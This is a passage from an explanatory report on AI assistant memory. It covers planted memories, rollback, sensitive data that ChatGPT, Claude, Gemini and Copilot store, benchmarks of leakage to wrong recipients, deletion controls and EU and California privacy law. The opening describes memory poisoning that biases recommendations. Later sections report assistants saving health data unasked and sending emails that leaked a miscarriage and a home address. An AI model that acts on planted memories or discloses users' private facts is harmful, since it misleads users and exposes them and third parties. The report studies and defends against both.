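Neither version does much to prevent biased advice, because a planted memory that favors one company's software can change a recommendation without a payment, a message or any other action that could be blocked. To resist the kind of promotion Microsoft found, an assistant also has to avoid treating an outside opinion as the user's preference.

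### Logging and rolling back

Some planted entries will get through, so someone has to be able to find and remove them. Logs make them easier to find. For example, Amazon's service can record every prompt and response, along with the agent's use of memory, so an investigator can trace when an instruction entered a summary.

To remove planted items, the system needs to know which entries came from the malicious source. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew every document that had carried a planted item. Without source records, 67% to 93% of the stored planted items remained, depending on the model, while none remained with source records. But these records covered everything the model wrote in a session after reading an outside document, so withdrawing one document could also delete legitimate facts from the same session. Motwani did not measure how many. Restoring an earlier version of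 the whole store would usually delete even more legitimate facts.

A rollback also can't take back an email or payment the assistant has already sent, and it happens only after somebody notices a problem. In Unit 42's demonstration, the user got the trip they had asked for, so they had no reason to look for a problem.

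## Limiting what is inferred and disclosed about people

People tell assistants sensitive facts about their health, money and families to get help with a task, and an extractor may keep those facts long after the task is finished. Researchers know most about how this works in ChatGPT, because some of its users have donated the personal data that European law lets them download.

### What ChatGPT stored about real users

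In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash and colleagues studied the donated ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations. Fifteen of them had no saved memories. For the other 65, ChatGPT had written a total of 2,050 memories during 1,058 conversations.

Only 84 memories (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember", "store" or "note that". The researchers attributed the other 96% to ChatGPT's own initiative. Their search would have missed requests that were worded differently, so the share ChatGPT saved on its own initiative may be slightly lower.

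GPT-4o then labeled what the memories contained:

| Content | Share of memories | Share of participants with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data, as EU law defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health, religion or political views | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological content, such as wishes, plans, feelings or beliefs | 52% | 97% |

Health was the most common protected topic, and 35% of participants had a memory about it. The psychological category is very broad. Nearly three-quarters of it is desires, which can be as ordinary as a goal for the month, but it also includes a memory that someone fears failure when making major career decisions.

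OpenAI's policy at the time was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive details unless the user asked. But about 144 of the 2,050 memories (7%) were about protected topics, and users had made only 84 requests to save something. Even if all 84 requests had been about protected topics, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 of these memories without being asked.

Most memories stayed close to what people had written. On average, 84% of a memory's wording overlapped with the user's history, although that history included earlier memories as well as messages. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. GPT-4o rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased from the history, 14% as logically inferred, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." Some of the apparently unsupported memories came from uploaded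 files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

The figures for personal data are rough. On a sample of 100 memories, GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. Agreement was higher for psychological content, at 93%. Nearly all participants lived in the United States or Europe. The study also covers only notes that ChatGPT saved during conversations, not the background profile that OpenAI has since made central to its memory. A profile drawn from many chats could well contain more inferences, but this study can't show whether it does.

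In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella reports similar results from a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 users. About 65% of the memories held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. The most sensitive were 23 with medical records, some listing drugs and doses, and two with working credentials copied word for word. Fortune (2024) had reported that ChatGPT's memory feature was designed to refuse to save passwords. GPT-5 labeled the memories, and Garimella describes the results as a first pass that still needs checking.

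Newer products also store a lot without being asked. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) created accounts for two fictional people with 83 personal attributes each and mentioned these details during ordinary tasks. They then deleted the chats but left the memories, and counted an attribute as stored if it appeared in the visible memory or if the assistant revealed it when asked. The table shows the results for four assistants, first when the user only mentioned the details, then when the user pasted in text that happened to contain words like "remember".

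| Assistant | Stored after ordinary mentions | Stored after pasted text with memory words |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 44.6% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 47.0% |

Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers, in the first test, but it stored half of them in the second. Real users rarely reveal so much about themselves in so few chats. The researchers tested only free accounts and finished in July 2026, before Anthropic introduced its current rules on sensitive topics.

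#### Rewording the question

Users can prevent some of these memories by wording their questions without reference to themselves. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what memory a message might produce and suggests a more general wording. For example, it could turn "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers tested the rewriting method on about 36 messages that had produced memories. Human annotators judged that 96% to 100% of the rewritten messages revealed less about the user, depending on how the model had been adapted, and that 87% to 91% still led to an equally useful answer. The test was small, and the method works only when the answer doesn't depend on the personal details. For example, someone who asks whether their symptoms suggest diabetes needs to give their age and test results.

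### What scattered remarks reveal together

A system can infer something sensitive that the user never said. Suppose a user asks for a wine substitute in March because they have stopped drinking. In April they ask which soft cheeses are pasteurized, and in May they mention that they can't fly after September. Together, these remarks suggest that the user is pregnant.

The arithmetic shows how quickly this happens. Suppose that 3% of similar users are pregnant, and that each remark is five times as likely to come from someone who is. If the remarks are independent, the odds of pregnancy after $n$ of them are

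$\dfrac{0.03}{0.97} \times 5^n$

The probability that the user is pregnant is 13% after one remark, 44% after two and 79% after three. A background process that reads many conversations together can readily notice this, since finding patterns across chats is part of its purpose. It might then store "User is probably pregnant", which is sensitive if true and misleading if the user has only changed their diet and planned a busy autumn. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) points out that California's privacy law treats inferences used to profile a consumer as personal information.

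Combining entries can also reveal who somebody is. Few of the people who live in Berlin are senior data engineers at a particular company there with a pregnant wife named Maria. Among the 577 users in Garimella's sample with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification from their combined entries and 2.3% at high risk.

In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants reveal such combined facts. They wrote 288 cases in which a sensitive fact follows from several sessions but from no single one. For instance, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory in a third session shows the code stands for a counseling program at a particular clinic. Later the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list, and the assistant should provide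 it without mentioning counseling.

With six memory systems, the answering model revealed the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when it read the full history. A case counted only if at least two of three answers named the right person, service, place and date. The model revealed the fact less often with the memory systems partly because they had lost some of the information. LangMem, which had the lowest rate, supplied all the necessary details in only 60.2% of attempts. With A-Mem, however, the model revealed the fact in 15 cases from retrieved memories but not from the full history.

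The researchers tried several protections. The table shows their results with A-Mem.

| Protection | Sensitive fact revealed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20% |
| Stronger privacy instructions | 13.2% | 20% |
| Replace shared names and codes that link entries | 5.6% | 19% |
| Load only the closest entry | 0% | 13% |
| Mask personal details | 0% | 5% |
| Have a second model edit the answer | 0% | 28% |

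Replacing the links nearly doubled refusals and made answers less helpful on tasks that needed the content of the memories, so its drawbacks are larger than they first appear. Editing the answer raised the completion rate mainly because many tasks counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details. The editing model was also told what each task permitted, which a real assistant would have to infer. All the figures come from a 9-billion-parameter model that completed few tasks even without protections, so a leading model could behave quite differently.

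The results still show why screening each entry as it arrives isn't enough. An extractor that excludes health information would probably let "User is looking for pasteurized cheese" through, and rightly so, because that entry reveals little until it is combined with the others. The system has to check again when it merges entries into a profile or loads several at once.

### The right fact for the wrong recipient

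A fact that is fine to store can still be harmful to repeat. Patients tell their doctors about high blood pressure but may not want their landlords to know. Under *contextual integrity*, a theory the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, privacy depends on whether information flows appropriately. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) summarizes appropriateness as depending on people's roles, the purpose and the norms of the setting, so no fact is simply public or private.

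As assistants write more messages on behalf of users, they have more chances to disclose something inappropriate. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models avoid this, using ten fictional users with about 147 attributes each. A model received all of a user's memories and wrote messages for about 46 tasks, such as applying for a loan or booking a medical exam. For each task, GPT-5 labeled which attributes were necessary to share and which were inappropriate. It did this from the viewpoints of people with strong, moderate and weak privacy concerns, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.

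They used two measures:

- **Violation** is the share of attributes that the model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, over all tasks and five attempts at each.
- **Completeness** is the average share of necessary attributes that the model included.

Both are needed, because a model that reveals nothing commits no violations but also can't help anyone get a loan. The table shows six of the eight models tested.

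| Model | Violation | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

These rates don't mean that a quarter of GPT-5's messages leaked something. With one task and one attempt, its violation rate was 0.1%. It rose to 9.6% after 40 tasks and to 25.1% with five attempts at each. If a model has a probability $p$ of revealing an attribute in each message, the chance that it does so at least once in $n$ messages is

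$1 - (1 - p)^n$

An attribute with a 1% chance of appearing in each message has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 200 messages. A user can't take back a disclosure, so the cumulative rate is more relevant than the per-message rate for an assistant that someone uses for years.

Most published examples are obvious mistakes. One model told a financial aid office about a change in blood pressure medication, and another gave a benefits coordinator the case number of the user's divorce. But models had particular trouble separating necessary from unnecessary details on the same subject. GPT-5 gave the financial aid office 81.7% of the financial details the office needed and 14.3% of those it shouldn't have had. *PiSAs* (2026) found the same pattern in systems with several users, where private details that looked relevant to the task were much harder to suppress than clearly unrelated ones.

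Telling GPT-5 to be more careful reduced violations but also made it omit more of what the recipient needed. Increasing the size of Qwen-3 helped only up to a point. Letting a model reason before writing was more promising because it reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. Training can also increase violations. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a model that, after further training to be helpful, mentioned an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

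*CIMemories* tested models released in 2024 and 2025, without tools. GPT-5 wrote the test's labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have helped its score. In a newer test, Jarin and colleagues used Gemini, a real product with access to email. They had it send messages from an account with stored memories, and counted a detail as leaked if it reached the recipient without appearing in that conversation. This happened in 31.9% of attempts, and 71% of the attributes leaked at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport numbers mostly did not leak. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, and their threat model relies on prompts that trigger the leak, so the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary emails would leak details.

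Disclosing a remembered fact to the user can also be inappropriate, or at least badly timed. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants bring up sensitive history when nothing in the current request calls for it. Irrelevant mentions of harmless facts are mostly just annoying, but someone who asks for baby-shower games while a colleague is looking at the screen may not want the reply to mention their miscarriage, even though they once chose to discuss it.

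### Rules about what to keep

The safest way to avoid disclosing a fact is not to store it. By default, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics or gender identity. The first time it declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice with an option to turn on sensitive topics, according to Anthropic. If the user accepts, Claude then saves such topics and displays a notice each time. Turning the setting off removes what Claude saved under it.

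Some information, including government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history and immigration status, stays out of memory even if the user asks Claude to keep it.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, OpenAI promised in 2024 to steer ChatGPT away from remembering details such as health information unless the user explicitly asked. A help page about a yearly recap feature still says that ChatGPT is trained this way (OpenAI). But the main help page on memory only warns, "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it" (OpenAI). The statements are compatible, since training doesn't always work, but they leave users unsure how much protection to expect.

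Other rules limit where a memory can go:

| Rule | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in for sensitive topics | Storing a diagnosis by default | Several harmless entries that together imply the diagnosis |
| List of things never stored | Storing an ID number, even on request | Anything not on the list |
| Separate memory for each project | Using a fact from therapy notes in a job application | Sending a fact to the wrong person within one project |
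| Storage on the user's device | The provider keeping its own copy of the store | Including a stored fact in an email |

Separate projects come closest to contextual integrity, because they keep information in the setting where the user shared it. They also make it harder to combine scattered remarks. With ChatGPT's project-only memory, chats inside a project and chats outside it can't draw on each other. But the user has to sort their conversations into projects in advance, and a single project can still mix settings, as when one about moving house includes messages to a doctor, an employer and a landlord.

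Storing memories on the user's own machine reduces what a breach of a company's servers could expose. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) warns that a memory store concentrates sensitive information in one place, and describes a memory system that can run entirely on the operator's own machine. However, if the answering model runs in the cloud, the entries loaded for it still leave the device. For example, Claude Code keeps its notes on the user's computer but has to send the ones it uses to Anthropic's model.

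Anthropic hasn't published tests of how reliably Claude applies its new rules. The ChatGPT data gives some reason for caution, because one small sample contained about 60 protected memories even though a similar policy was in force. A setting users can see and a notice for each save should at least make mistakes easier to spot.

### People who never used the assistant

Garimella found identifying information about people other than the user in 703 memories, or 5.8%. These memories belonged to more than a quarter of the users and included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, and the behavior of former partners. None of these people agreed to the storage, and a legal right to access or erase an entry is little use to someone who doesn't know it exists.

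Such entries are part of what makes memory useful, so developers can't simply ban them. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude remembers, and gives the example of drafting an update for a manager in the style she likes. The birthday menu discussed earlier depends on knowing that a friend, Priya, is allergic to nuts. That is health information about a third party, but leaving it out would put Priya at risk.

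Contextual integrity is a reasonable standard here. Priya presumably mentioned the allergy so that friends could take it into account, so using it to plan a meal is appropriate, but telling her employer is not. An extractor can reduce the damage from a leak by writing "a close friend" when the name isn't needed, and by leaving out complaints, rumors and guesses about other people. Priya's name is useful because the user may later ask who is coming and what they can eat.

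Consent is harder to arrange for people the user mentions. Claude's setting for sensitive topics lets users decide about their own health information, but a user who turns it on may also be deciding for a sister with cancer. Anthropic describes the default in terms of "your health" and doesn't explain how it treats other people's health. The main disclosure tests don't settle how well assistants protect other people, because they mostly measure whether facts about the user reach the wrong recipient. The emails Gemini sent did include family members' names.

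Confusing these people with the user, as in the earlier example of the vegetarian sister, can also be dangerous. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system then infers that the user is no longer allergic.

### Sensitive facts that users want remembered

Allergies and disabilities are often the facts users are most tired of repeating. Someone who uses a wheelchair needs step-free routes in every travel plan, and someone with celiac disease needs every recipe to be gluten-free. If the assistant forgets the condition, the user has to disclose it again in each new conversation, so forgetting does little to protect their privacy.

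Remembering can also improve medical advice. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a traveler whose nurse had suggested four vaccinations. ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results the traveler had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. This is one anecdote, but ChatGPT would probably have missed the fifth vaccination if its memory had excluded health information.

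*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites studies in which ChatGPT users valued being remembered but felt that this strained their privacy, and often only partly understood what the system had stored. These findings support asking users instead of deciding for them. They also suggest asking when users understand what is at stake, such as just after the assistant has declined to save an allergy.

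An extractor can often store what a user needs without storing the diagnosis behind it. The memory "User needs step-free routes" is enough to plan a trip and reveals less than the name of a disease, though a reader could still guess at a disability. To answer a question about drug interactions, however, the assistant needs the actual condition and medication, preferably stored in a separate project for health.

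Both companies are most cautious about memory in workplaces that handle health information. Claude's memory isn't available to organizations with agreements under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, the improved memory is off by default, and OpenAI tells healthcare staff not to enter protected health information when using this memory. These limits protect patients, but clinicians have to supply the relevant history each time.

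Claude's opt-in is a sensible compromise for ordinary users, but a single setting covers every sensitive topic. Someone who turns it on so Claude will remember a gluten allergy also allows it to save their religion and politics. They can delete those entries later, but separate settings would let Claude remember the allergy without the person having to watch for entries on other sensitive topics.

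## Letting users see, correct and delete what was inferred

To delete an entry, a user has to know it exists. With a list of saved notes, they can read every line and remove what they don't want. Background extraction makes this harder because the user doesn't know what the extractor has concluded about them. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that a wrong assumption made in the background is much harder to see than a wrong fact people stated themselves, which they can quickly find and delete.

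One entry may also be inferred from several conversations. In the earlier example, remarks about wine, cheese and flying in three chats together suggested a pregnancy. None of the chats contains the word "pregnant", so a user who searched the history for it would find nothing to delete. If the user identified the three chats and deleted one, the other two would still support the conclusion.

If a user deletes a memory entry but keeps the chats it came from, the next background run can recreate the entry. Suppose a system rebuilds the profile every night and has a 3% chance each time of recreating the entry. If the nights are independent, the entry has about a 60% chance of returning within 30 nights.

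### What users can read and correct

ChatGPT's improved memory gives users a summary that they can correct by typing a correction or highlighting a passage. They can also tell ChatGPT which topics to bring up and when. But OpenAI warns that the summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that it doesn't display individually. One user in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* compared Saved Memories to a database and Memory Summary to a dashboard, and worried that detailed notes about medication and follow-up dates would shrink to a line saying that the user has insomnia and takes sleep medication.

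ChatGPT also lists sources, such as a past chat, a file or an email, below some replies. These help a user trace a strange recommendation, although OpenAI says they may not show every factor behind the reply. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the information but does not delete the original source, though users could easily think it does.

Claude lists its memories as topics that the user can open, edit or delete, and Anthropic says this list shows "exactly what Claude remembers about you". A correction to a topic applies to every later conversation. This gives users more control than an incomplete summary, but they can't tell from an entry where it came from. Anthropic says Claude links to the original chats when it refers to past conversations, but doesn't mention links from the topics.

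Gemini also has an editable summary, which eligible users can open in settings or by asking, "What do you know about me?" They can add details, fix mistakes and delete information there, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary that may omit details, or a list of saved memories | A list of topics | A summary, for eligible users |
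| How to correct it | Edit the summary or tell ChatGPT | Edit the topic or tell Claude | Edit the summary |
| What deleting a chat does | Leaves any separate saved memory | Leaves the topics | Stops personalization from that chat |
| How to clear memory | "Delete and turn off memory", which keeps the chats | "Reset memory", which includes projects | Delete the summary's contents and the chats |
| Chats that add nothing to memory | Temporary chats | Incognito chats | Temporary chats |

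### Pausing, resetting and temporary chats

Pausing Claude's memory keeps the existing topics but stops Claude from using them or adding more. Resetting it permanently deletes everything, including project memories.

In ChatGPT, "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the remembered information shown in the summary but not the past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats if the user turns memory back on. Some users have a separate setting for chat history. If they turn it off, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days but keeps the saved memories. Even with memory off, OpenAI may use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations.

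Temporary chats prevent new memories, but ChatGPT can still use old ones in a temporary chat. To prevent this, the user has to select "Unpersonalized" before the conversation starts and can't change the choice afterward. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, which ChatGPT may then use for memory. Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for 72 hours, partly so that Gemini can respond and partly for safety.

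Claude's incognito chats don't appear in the user's history, but Anthropic keeps them for at least 30 days, and an organization's owners can export them on Team and Enterprise plans. Employees therefore can't rely on incognito mode to hide a chat from their employer.

### Defaults and employers' controls

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users and off for Team and Enterprise plans until an owner turns it on. Owners can't view or edit a member's individual memories, but administrators can export them with the conversation history. If an owner turns memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organization. Anthropic logs that the owner changed the setting but doesn't log members' edits to their own memories.

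Google gives employees less choice in Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant. Google's *Configure personalization and memory* says memory is on by default and only an administrator can turn it off entirely. Employees can stop the assistant from learning from their conversations, disconnect sources such as email, and delete saved memories.

For a time, some work and school users of the ordinary Gemini app couldn't delete their chats either, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*, which told them that their administrator controlled their activity. The University of Michigan's *Delete and start temporary chats in Google Gemini* says that chat deletion became available in its accounts on June 21, 2026.

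When someone merges a personal account into a ChatGPT Business workspace, their memories merge too, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ (Business Version)*, so it makes sense to review those memories before accepting the invitation.

### Following one deletion through the layers

Suppose a user asks Claude for help with a cover letter and mentions that they plan to leave their job at Birch in January. Claude saves the plan under a topic about work. The next day, the user regrets mentioning it and deletes the chat.

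Under Claude's older daily synthesis, this was enough to remove the plan from memory. Under the current design, the topic remains, so Claude could mention the plan if the user later asks for help with a performance review.

The same happens when a chat expires. A company might delete chats after 90 days so that it doesn't keep old personal data, but memories drawn from those chats would remain. Anthropic also says that memory follows the organization's retention policies, but doesn't explain how this fits with memories that remain after their chats are deleted. A company with a strict retention period should ask Anthropic about this before turning memory on.

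Deleting only the topic isn't enough either. On paid plans, Claude can search past chats, so it could still find the cover letter. The user has to delete both, and other copies may remain:

| Layer | What may remain after the user deletes only the chat | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The provider's copy during its retention period | The end of that period |
| Memory entry | "User plans to leave Birch in January" | Deleting the entry |
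| Profile | The same plan in different words | Rebuilding the profile without it |
| Search index | Embeddings of the chat or the entry | Deleting them along with the text |
| Logs and backups | Earlier copies of any of these | A fixed expiry date, and repeating the deletion after any restore |

The older Claude design handled the first three layers together because it regularly rebuilt the profile from the remaining chats. A system that writes lasting entries can achieve the same result only if it records which chats each entry came from.

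ChatGPT's deletion instructions have grown longer as its memory has drawn on more sources. In June 2026, OpenAI told users to delete the saved memory and the chat where they had shared the information. It now tells them to remove the information from the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in the Library, and connected apps. The changes can take time to spread, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. This procedure is reasonable for a phone number, which the user can search for, but much less practical for an inference drawn from several harmless remarks.

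Google's rule is simpler: users delete a past chat to stop Gemini from using information from it. But when Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats in their test and left the memories, Gemini still had about a third of the personal details. Some may have been in saved instructions, which Google keeps until the user deletes them. Deleting a chat also doesn't remove it from Google's records if human reviewers have read it. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account and keeps them for up to three years. If the information came from a connected app such as Gmail, Gemini may keep using it for days after the user deletes the email.

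OpenAI may train its models on chats and memories from personal accounts unless the user turns this off. Deleting a memory stops the software from loading it, but doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it.

### What European law requires

Loomba and Leong point out that assistants usually keep memories in searchable storage, which is more like an ordinary database of personal information than like a model's weights. Companies therefore can't easily argue that they are unable to find or change an entry.

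The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, gives people three rights that matter most here:

- **Access** (Article 15) lets them obtain a copy of the personal data that a company is processing about them. If the data didn't come from them, the company must also provide any available information about its source.
- **Rectification** (Article 16) lets them have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement.
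- **Erasure** (Article 17) applies in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, or when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis. ISW Legal's *Article 17 Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* lists exceptions for legal obligations, the public interest and free expression.

A company normally has one month to respond to a request. It must also pass a correction or deletion on to anyone it gave the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

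European regulators consider the right of access to cover inferences. Their 2022 draft guidance, as described in Hogan Lovells' *New EU guidance on GDPR right of access open for public consultation*, includes inferred data and requires the company to provide the actual data instead of a summary. On this reading, ChatGPT's memory summary alone would not fully answer a formal access request. According to the final version, the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023), the purpose of access is to let people check that the data is accurate and lawfully used, which also makes it easier to have the data corrected or erased.

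Court rulings support this. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data can include opinions and assessments about someone. In 2023 it ruled that people can obtain extracts from documents or databases if they need them to exercise their rights, taking into account the rights of others (quoted in Mondaq's *Some useful clarifications on right of access under GDPR*). That could matter when a memory entry makes sense only alongside the conversation it came from.

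Article 9 prohibits companies from processing *special categories* of data, including health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In *OT* (2022), the Court applied this rule to information that only indirectly revealed someone's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, an inferred pregnancy would probably count as health data even if the user never mentioned it.

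Rights over inferences are harder to apply than rights over an address. *Tell me something new*, a legal analysis, warns that access requests will reveal little if the rights exclude inferred profiles, but that including them could conflict with companies' trade secrets and other people's privacy. For example, the entry about Priya's nut allergy concerns both Priya and the user who mentioned it. If Priya asked for a copy, the company would have to avoid disclosing the user's conversations.

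The legal basis for a memory feature also affects what users can demand. For users under EU or UK law, Google bases Gemini's Memory feature on consent, which they can withdraw at any time. Withdrawing consent could support a request to erase the insights Gemini derived from their chats. It wouldn't necessarily require Google to erase the chats themselves, because Google relies on other legal grounds for much of its processing of them.

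#### Guidance on memory in agents

Regulators have begun to apply these rules to agents that keep memories. Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance in February 2026. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* stresses that the guidance is not an enforcement ruling. According to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*, companies need to know where personal data is stored, including in memories, logs and outside services, and access requests may cover users' prompts. apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output* reports that the authority also recommends strict retention periods and keeping an organization's memory separate from each user's. The authority considers traceability necessary for answering requests, so a memory store that doesn't record where its contents came from could create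 a legal problem as well as a technical one.

The EU's data protection supervisor has warned that memory that lasts beyond a task raises the risk of unexpected retention and use, according to Mondaq's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI*.

#### California

California's privacy law gives consumers a right to correct inaccurate information. In 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that their right to know what a business holds about them extends to inferences the business generates internally. But the right to delete covers information that the business "has collected from the consumer", which may not include its own inferences. A Californian could therefore be entitled to see and correct an inferred memory such as "User is probably pregnant" but have no clear right to delete it.

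### Whether people understand the controls

These rights and settings help only if people know what the assistant has stored. In the studies mentioned earlier, ChatGPT users often understood this only partly. The forum complaints about ChatGPT's summary suggest one reason. A user who had relied on saved memories could usually identify the item behind a bad answer and fix it. With the summary, they could no longer tell what information the model had, what it was inferring or why a reply had changed. They wanted a version history and exact memories that the background process couldn't rewrite. An OpenAI representative replied that the summary was not meant to replace saved memories and passed the complaints on.

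People who post in a forum are more likely than other users to be unhappy or to use memory heavily, so the thread can't show how common the problem is. A more informative test would give people a profile with one false inference and ask them to remove that inference. Researchers could count how many people found it, how many deleted all its sources, and how many profiles were still free of it after the next background run.

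### Moving memories between assistants

Users can also move their memories to another company's assistant. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes two ways to do this. Users can paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, then copy the resulting summary of what it remembers into Gemini. They can also upload a ZIP file of their full chat history, up to 5 GB. Google launched both methods in March 2026 and later announced them for the UK. Claude has an experimental import and export feature, and its data exports include all memories.

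The first method is quick, but it can make the old assistant's guesses look like the user's own statements. "User likes spicy food" may have started as an assumption by ChatGPT, but in Gemini it arrives in a message from the user, so an extractor that draws only on user messages would accept it. A planted memory could transfer the same way. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) uses the example of Google's own demonstration, in which the pasted text includes a description of itself as "a durable synthesis" of a person's memories. Gaertner observes that nobody wrote this text and that a system had assembled it from months of passing remarks.

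The old assistant may also omit or invent details when it writes the summary, so the summary can't replace a formal copy of the data. The law may not require a complete transfer either, because the GDPR's right to move data to another company (Article 20) covers data that the person "provided", which may exclude a company's inferences.

Uploading the full history keeps the original wording but lets the new assistant make its own inferences from every old chat. A user who deleted an entry from ChatGPT's memory but kept the chat could see the same inference appear in Gemini. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models. Users can delete a single imported chat or everything from one ZIP file, but uploading the file again would presumably restore what they had deleted. Importing also leaves the original data with the old company, and the user has to delete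 it there separately.

### A checklist for deletion that works

When a user deletes an entry, the developer has to stop the extractor from adding it again. The system could keep a list of conclusions the extractor must not save, but a list that blocks "User is probably pregnant" would still contain the information the user wanted removed. Storing only a hash of the exact sentence would reveal less, but it wouldn't block "User may be expecting a baby", which has a different hash.

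A better default is to block the source messages. The software records their identifiers and excludes them from later extraction, without storing the inference itself. New messages could still lead to the same inference, so users should also be able to block a whole topic, with a warning that the system has to store that choice.

Deletion should then work as follows:

1. **Record every source.** Each entry needs links that survive merging and point to individual messages, not whole sessions.
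2. **Separate statements from inferences.** The user should see which entries they stated and which the system concluded, with the evidence beside each one.
3. **Name each action clearly.** "Correct", "stop mentioning", "delete this memory" and "delete this memory and its sources" do different things.
4. **Recheck entries when a chat disappears.** If $S$ is the set of messages behind an entry and $D$ is the set the user deleted, the software should delete the entry when $S \subseteq D$. If some sources remain, it should work the entry out again from those alone. The same rule should apply when chats expire.
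5. **Block re-extraction.** When a user deletes an entry but keeps the chat, the extractor should skip the source messages from then on. Chat search needs the same block if the user doesn't want the assistant to find the information there.
6. **Remove the copies.** The deletion has to reach profiles, search indexes, cached prompts and other agents' stores. After restoring a backup, the developer has to apply all later deletions again before anyone uses it.
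7. **Tell the user what remains.** The confirmation should list any logs, backups, reviewed chats or connected apps that still contain the information, and give a date for each copy that will expire.
8. **Test for its return.** The developer should delete a known inference, run the background process several times, and restore a backup. Then they should ask about the inference directly and make ordinary requests that it would affect, since an assistant may deny remembering a pregnancy and still leave wine off the dinner menu.
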